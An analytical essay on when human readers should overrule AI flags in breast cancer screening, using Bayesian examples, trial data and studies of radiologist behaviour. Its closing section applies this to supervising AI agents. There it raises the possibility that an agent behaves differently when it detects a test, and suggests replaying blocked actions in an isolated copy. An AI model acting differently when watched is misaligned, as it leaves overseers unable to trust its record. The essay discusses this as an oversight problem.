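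Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 800 have cancer. A reader misses 20% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy women, and these errors are unrelated to the AI's. An AI that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 6% of healthy women will flag 720 women with cancer and 5,952 without. The reader will clear 144 of the flagged women with cancer and 5,654 of those without. A woman whom the AI flags and the reader clears has a 2.5% chance of cancer (144 out of 5,798), so the reader is right to dismiss the flag.

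A stronger AI detects 95% of cancers and wrongly flags 2% of healthy women, so it flags 760 women with cancer and 1,984 without. The reader clears 152 of the women with cancer and 1,885 of those without. A flagged woman whom the reader clears now has a 7.5% chance of having cancer, so dismissing the flag is a mistake, even though the reader is as accurate as before.

| Opinions on the mammogram | Chance of cancer, weaker AI | Chance of cancer, stronger AI |
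|---|---|---|
| AI flag, no human opinion yet | 10.8% | 27.7% |
| AI flag, human "yes" | 66% | 86% |
| AI flag, human "no" | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| AI all-clear, human "yes" | 1.4% | 0.7% |

Almost all of the change in the third row comes from the fall in false flags. If the AI detected 95% of cancers but still wrongly flagged 6% of healthy women, the chance of cancer after a human "no" would be only 2.6%. The decision changes only if t is between 2.5% and 7.5%. A programme with a t of 2% should recall the woman in both cases, and a programme with a t of 10% should recall her in neither.

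### When the AI and the reader make the same mistakes

The errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands found that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*).

If the reader and the AI tend to miss the same cancers, the cancers the AI flags will be easier than average for the reader to see, so a human "no" is better evidence that the woman is healthy. In the example, the stronger AI misses 40 cancers. If the reader misses all 40 too, only 120 of the reader's 160 misses are among the flagged women, and the chance of cancer after a "no" falls from 7.5% to 6.0%. Even if the reader also cleared every healthy woman the AI flagged, the chance would be 5.7%. With these accuracy figures, no amount of overlap would justify dismissing the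 stronger AI's flags at a t of 5%.

False alarms shared by the reader and the AI have the opposite effect. If the reader clears only 80% of the healthy women whom the weaker AI flags, instead of 95%, the chance of cancer after the reader's "no" rises from 2.5% to 2.9%. It would reach 5% only if the reader cleared fewer than half of these women.

Overlap in the cancers that two human readers miss matters more. In Stockholm, Aberdeen and Hungary, flags raised by the AI alone reached a panel or reviewer after two people had found nothing suspicious. If the second reader's errors were independent of the first's, a second "no" would cut the chance that a flag from the stronger AI was cancer from 7.5% to 1.7%. If the second reader missed 80% of the cancers that the first had missed, the chance would fall only to 6.4%. A second "no" from a colleague with similar training may therefore be much weaker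 evidence against cancer than the panel thinks.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call a similar mistake "correlation neglect". In their model, people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information, even though both are partly based on the same evidence.

A programme can avoid these assumptions by counting later cancers. In London, arbitrators dismissed the AI flags of 2,400 women, of whom 93 had cancer (3.9%, approximate 95% confidence interval 3.1% to 4.7%). On average, dismissing those flags was right if t is 5% and wrong if t is 3%.

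### How much weight radiologists give the AI

The calculation above assumes that people combine the two opinions correctly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists did not. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their average performance, but seeing patient information that the AI lacked did. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as if it were independent of what they had seen themselves.

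*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports that the radiologists gave their own judgement an estimated weight of 0.87 and the AI's 0.26. Someone who correctly combined two independent opinions would give each a weight of 1. In the example, a breast radiologist who used the estimated weights and knew how common cancer was would make a serious underestimate after saying "no" to a case the stronger AI had flagged, putting the chance of cancer at about 0.6% instead of 7.5%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reanalysed the same data, also found that the radiologists neglected the AI's advice.

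A radiologist can give the AI too little weight on average and still search less carefully when it has marked nothing. Underweighting the AI therefore need not conflict with the reader experiments in which wrong AI output misled radiologists.

### Letting the AI decide some cases and people the rest

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a human alone or to the AI alone, and few to a human with the AI's help. The later paper, revised in August 2026, tested this idea with an online fact-checking task. Members of the public judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The researchers compared how often people were right at each level of that estimate with how often the AI would have been right alone.

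In the best arrangement, the AI decided whether a statement was true if it put the probability below about 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. The researchers then calculated what would happen with a newer model.

| Who decides | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything after seeing the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
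| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the best arrangement | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Letting people overrule the AI on every statement raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points with the older model but was predicted to lower it by 3.4 points with the newer one. The prediction assumes that people respond to a given estimate in the same way whichever model produces it. The task also counted both kinds of error equally, whereas in screening a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. The percentages therefore don't apply to screening, but it is probably still true there that as the AI improves, a person's opinion should change the decision in fewer cases.

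Google DeepMind (2023) introduced CoDoC, software that learns from past cases whether to rely on the AI or defer to clinicians. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* lists the three things it needs: the AI's outputs on a set of images, the clinicians' diagnoses of the same images, and whether each patient had the disease. From these, it can learn at which AI scores the clinicians have been more reliable. On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading with arbitration, without missing more cancers.

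With a system like CoDoC, nobody overrules the AI on an individual woman's case, because the software has already assigned the decision to either the AI or a clinician. CoDoC's results come from old images and what DeepMind calls hypothetical settings. The system would also need retraining when the AI or the clinicians changed, and the data on missed cancers needed for that take years to become available.

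Verboom and colleagues tested a simpler version on 41,469 Dutch mammograms. They set the confidence thresholds using half of the women and tested them on the other half. The AI decided alone when it was confident, and two radiologists read the remaining 61.9% of examinations. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 under ordinary double reading, and the detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000 with both methods. But an AI's uncertainty poorly predicts where people do well, since these radiologists also found the uncertain cases harder. CoDoC avoids this problem by learning from the clinicians' accuracy as well as the AI's.

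### Separate rules for dismissals and added recalls

A needless recall harms a woman equally whether a human or the AI first raised the suspicion, so a programme should use roughly the same t in both cases. The Stockholm panel does not seem to have done so. Among the women it recalled who had been flagged by two radiologists but not by the AI, only 2.5% had cancer, which suggests a t below 2.5%. The panel was far more selective with women flagged only by the AI.

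Even with the same t, the rules for overriding the AI need to change as it improves, because a radiologist's disagreement becomes a less reliable reason to dismiss a flag or to recall a woman the AI has cleared. A programme could require stronger grounds for recalling a cleared woman, as Copenhagen's radiologists may already do, with an exception for symptoms, which are not part of the AI's input.

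The rule for added recalls should also depend on what the reader has seen. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,257 women whom a German programme had recalled. If the programme had cancelled every recall for an area to which the AI gave no score, it would have prevented 30.1% of the false alarms but missed 17 of the 295 cancers that the readers had found. About 36 women would have avoided a false alarm for each missed cancer, which is a good trade at a t of 5%.

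Twelve of those 17 cancers showed calcifications and two showed a mass. Among women whose only findings were masses, cancelling recalls would have spared about 100 women a false alarm for each missed cancer. A programme could therefore let an AI all-clear outweigh a reader's suspicion about masses before doing the same for calcifications. The study used an early version of Transpara, so a programme would have to repeat the calculation with its current software.

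The Aberdeen panel had an explicit standard for dismissing flags. British reviewers grade the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers, and de Vries and colleagues told the panel to use the same grades, recalling any woman whose mammogram reviewers would later grade "satisfactory with learning points" or worse. The panel still dismissed 96% of the flags, so a written rule does not necessarily make people more willing to recall.

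A stricter option is to recall women with very high scores automatically. In Malmö, radiologists dismissed 301 flags among the first 490 women with the highest scores. At a t of 5%, automatic recall would have been better only if at least about 15 of those 301 women had a cancer that assessment could have found. Rates from Norway and London suggest that four to 12 did. The case for automatic recall at that score is therefore weak, but a stronger AI or a higher cut-off could change that.

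### What readers see, and when

A reader who judges the mammogram before seeing the AI's output gives a separate opinion, and the programme can record how often the AI changed that opinion. Showing the AI's output first may also reduce the reader's effort. In the fact-checking experiment, people used outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw the AI's estimate and 69% when they did not. Agarwal and colleagues found that this reduced effort made people's own judgements only slightly less accurate.

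The evidence that radiologists should judge a mammogram before seeing the AI's score is not decisive. The Malmö radiologists saw the score before they opened the mammogram, and the trial found 29% more cancers. A sensible compromise might be to show the score early if it only decides how many people read the examination, but to have readers record an independent opinion before anyone can dismiss a flag.

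Fewer marks would save time, since readers in Nottingham took longer over images with many marks. But raising the threshold for showing a mark could make false silence more common. It may be better to show a confidence value for each mark, as Warren and colleagues propose. Three levels might be enough, since people in the fact-checking experiment were right 72.5% of the time with a three-level signal and 72.3% with the exact probability.

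*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in which giving the AI earlier mammograms did not significantly change its accuracy (p = 0.13). This is the first evidence on whether the AI benefits from seeing the images that arbitrators often use to dismiss its flags. The result covers all examinations, however, and most of those are easy to clear. It would be more useful to know whether earlier mammograms remove the false flags that arbitrators now dismiss because nothing has changed since the earlier images. If they do, arbitrators will also lose one of their best reasons for overruling the AI.

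### Learning from past overrides

Over time, radiologists change how often they overrule an AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced AI for finding pulmonary embolisms, blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. The override rate alone can't show whether they had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking it properly.

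The radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none. Unless their patients were very different, some must have been overruling the AI too often or too rarely. Feedback to individual readers could help, but none of the breast screening studies described here tested it. The feedback should include flags that readers rightly dismissed as well as cancers they missed, because arbitrators who saw only their missed cancers might start accepting flags indiscriminately.

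Routinely checking dismissed AI flags against later cancer diagnoses would supply the outcomes that CoDoC needs and show at which scores dismissals stop being justified. Eisemann and colleagues plan a similar follow-up for rejected alerts.

Having other readers review a random sample of the AI flags that readers dismissed would give results within days, but it would measure whether readers agree rather than whether the dismissals were correct. In London, a new set of arbitrators changed the outcome for 47 women with cancer even when the AI played no part. A second review could identify readers who dismiss far more flags than their colleagues would, but it would not detect faint signs that all of them overlook.

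### An MRI scan instead of accepting or dismissing the flag

The ScreenTrustMRI trial, published online in the Lancet on 30 November 2026, tested a third option. The AI scored the mammograms of 59,810 women whom radiologists at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm had already cleared. It rated 4,555 of them (7.6%) as at high risk of a hidden cancer (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). The researchers randomly assigned 1,315 of these women either to be offered an MRI scan or to have ordinary screening alone.

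The main outcome was delayed detection, defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, the rate was 26.1 per 1,000 women without the offer (about 17 women) and 4.8 per 1,000 with it (about three women). The rate was just under 3 per 1,000 among women the AI rated as low risk, who were not part of the randomised comparison.

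In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that 559 of the 663 women offered an MRI scan had one. Radiologists called 95 of them for further tests and found 36 cancers, or 64 per 1,000 scans. The invasive cancers had a median size of 13 mm. The scans led to fewer than two false alarms for each cancer found. Recalling every woman in London whose AI flag arbitrators dismissed would have led to about 25.

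Part of that advantage comes from the scan itself, because MRI shows tumours that mammograms can miss. An ordinary recall, with more X-rays and ultrasound, would probably have missed some of the 36 cancers. The benefit B in the decision rule therefore depends on the follow-up test, so a flag that doesn't justify an ordinary recall could still justify an MRI scan.

Selecting women for MRI with the AI also worked better than selecting them by breast density, a common reason for offering MRI. The Dutch DENSE trial, which scanned women with extremely dense breasts, found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans. Hall reports that MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the Stockholm trial and 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE.

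Only about a third of the women invited in the trial took part, and they may have differed from those who declined. The scans found 36 cancers, about twice the number of delayed detections in the group not offered scans. Ordinary screening would have found some of the extra cancers while they were still small, and some might never have caused harm. Researchers don't yet know whether the scans save lives or are worth their cost, and regulators have not approved the AI for clinical use.

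Scanning capacity is another obstacle, because England would need up to 160,000 scans a year if it offered them to 7.6% of the women it screens. Salim and colleagues suggest that radiologists could reduce the number of scans by first looking again at the mammograms of women with very high scores. That would again let humans veto the AI's selections before a scan, with the same risk that they would dismiss what they cannot see.

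The AI's score combined a woman's underlying risk, the chance that her breast tissue was hiding a tumour, and suspicious signs in the image, so the trial does not show how often women with ordinary dismissed flags have cancer. Scanning 500 randomly chosen women with dismissed flags would be enough to estimate that rate. A programme would expect to find 12 or 13 cancers if the rate were 2.5%, and 37 or 38 if it were 7.5%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

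### Reasons to keep a veto over a more accurate AI

An AI that is more accurate on average can still become less accurate without warning. Suppose the stronger AI's false-positive rate drifted from 2% to 6% because a programme bought new X-ray machines. If the programme automatically recalled every flagged woman, it would recall about 4,000 more healthy women for every 100,000 screened. Readers with a veto would stop most of those recalls. The threshold drift in London shows that drift is a real risk. But new equipment does not necessarily cause problems. In the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, reading with AI was at least non-inferior on images from each of four manufacturers.

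Letting clinicians dismiss the AI's flags gives no protection if the AI starts to miss cancers. To catch those cancers, somebody has to read at least a sample of the mammograms it clears. Even then, the Dutch finding that radiologists and the AI struggle with the same examinations suggests that a human reader would catch fewer of the AI's misses than if their errors were independent.

Accountability is a reason to give someone authority over the software, but not necessarily to have a person read every mammogram. The EU's AI Act does not require that either. A clinical director who can raise the threshold, suspend the software or return a site to double reading also has a veto, and can decide when to use it based on evidence from thousands of women.

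Readers who never overrule the AI may lose the ability to do so when it fails, but this skill is harder to assess. The fall in overrides among the American radiologists could reflect lost skill or, equally, justified trust. Their monthly workload also nearly doubled, while their patients' mortality did not change. Regular practice on old mammograms with known AI errors would help readers maintain the skill and allow it to be measured.

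### Reasons to narrow it

The main argument for narrowing the veto is that people will overuse it if they give the AI a quarter of the weight it deserves. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, says in a 2025 RSNA announcement that "we're stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the physician Eric Topol argue for giving AI and radiologists clearly separate roles. They also suggest that independent bodies certify these arrangements, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

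A programme could narrow the veto gradually, starting with the highest scores. It might first require two people to agree before dismissing a flag at those scores, and later allow dismissal only for a stated reason that the AI could not have taken into account, such as an earlier biopsy of the same spot. Readers would then keep the veto where they have extra information, the only thing that improved radiologists' performance in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Each step should depend on the audit. If fewer than t of the women with dismissed flags at a given score turn out to have a cancer that a recall would have found, readers should keep their veto at that score.

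A programme can limit radiologists' veto over the examinations the AI clears without limiting their veto over those it flags, or the reverse. Stopping human reading of cleared examinations, as in the German scenario without human readers, saves far more time than automatically recalling the women the AI flags. It also hides the cancers the AI misses, so radiologists should keep reading a random sample of cleared examinations.

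### How far this applies to other AI systems

Human oversight of AI is unusually easy to study in breast screening. The AI makes the same yes-or-no decision millions of times, and programmes usually find out within a few years which women had cancer. The harm from a single error is serious but limited to one woman. Few tasks given to general-purpose AI have all these features.

A human check is still useful where the person's opinion can change which decision is best. That depends on which of them is more accurate, the person or the AI, and on how far their errors overlap. The verification gap also remains when a supervisor blocks an AI agent's action, because nobody sees what the action would have done, just as nobody tests a woman after a panel dismisses the flag on her mammogram.

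As AI improves, reliable outcomes to judge it against may become harder to find. In the fact-checking study, the researchers examined 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. An organisation that counted all 20 as AI errors would overestimate the need for human correction. Screening has a milder version of this problem, because a flag that looks false may mark a cancer that nobody has diagnosed yet.

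Whether to restrict human overrides also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Dismissing an AI flag removes a precaution, whereas stopping an AI agent usually adds one. If allowing a harmful action is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a supervisor should block any action that is more than 0.1% likely to be harmful. Most of those interventions would be mistaken, but the power to make them would still be worth having. The evidence that radiologists dismiss some correct flags is therefore a reason to restrict people's power to dismiss an AI's warnings, but a poor reason to restrict their power to stop an AI from acting.

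Mammography software gives the same score whether or not anyone will check it. A general AI agent might behave differently if it could detect a test, so its record under supervision may be a worse guide to what it would do alone. A company could run a random sample of blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system to see whether they would have caused harm, much as a screening programme could scan women whose AI flags clinicians dismissed. The result would be convincing only if the agent could not tell the copy from the real system.
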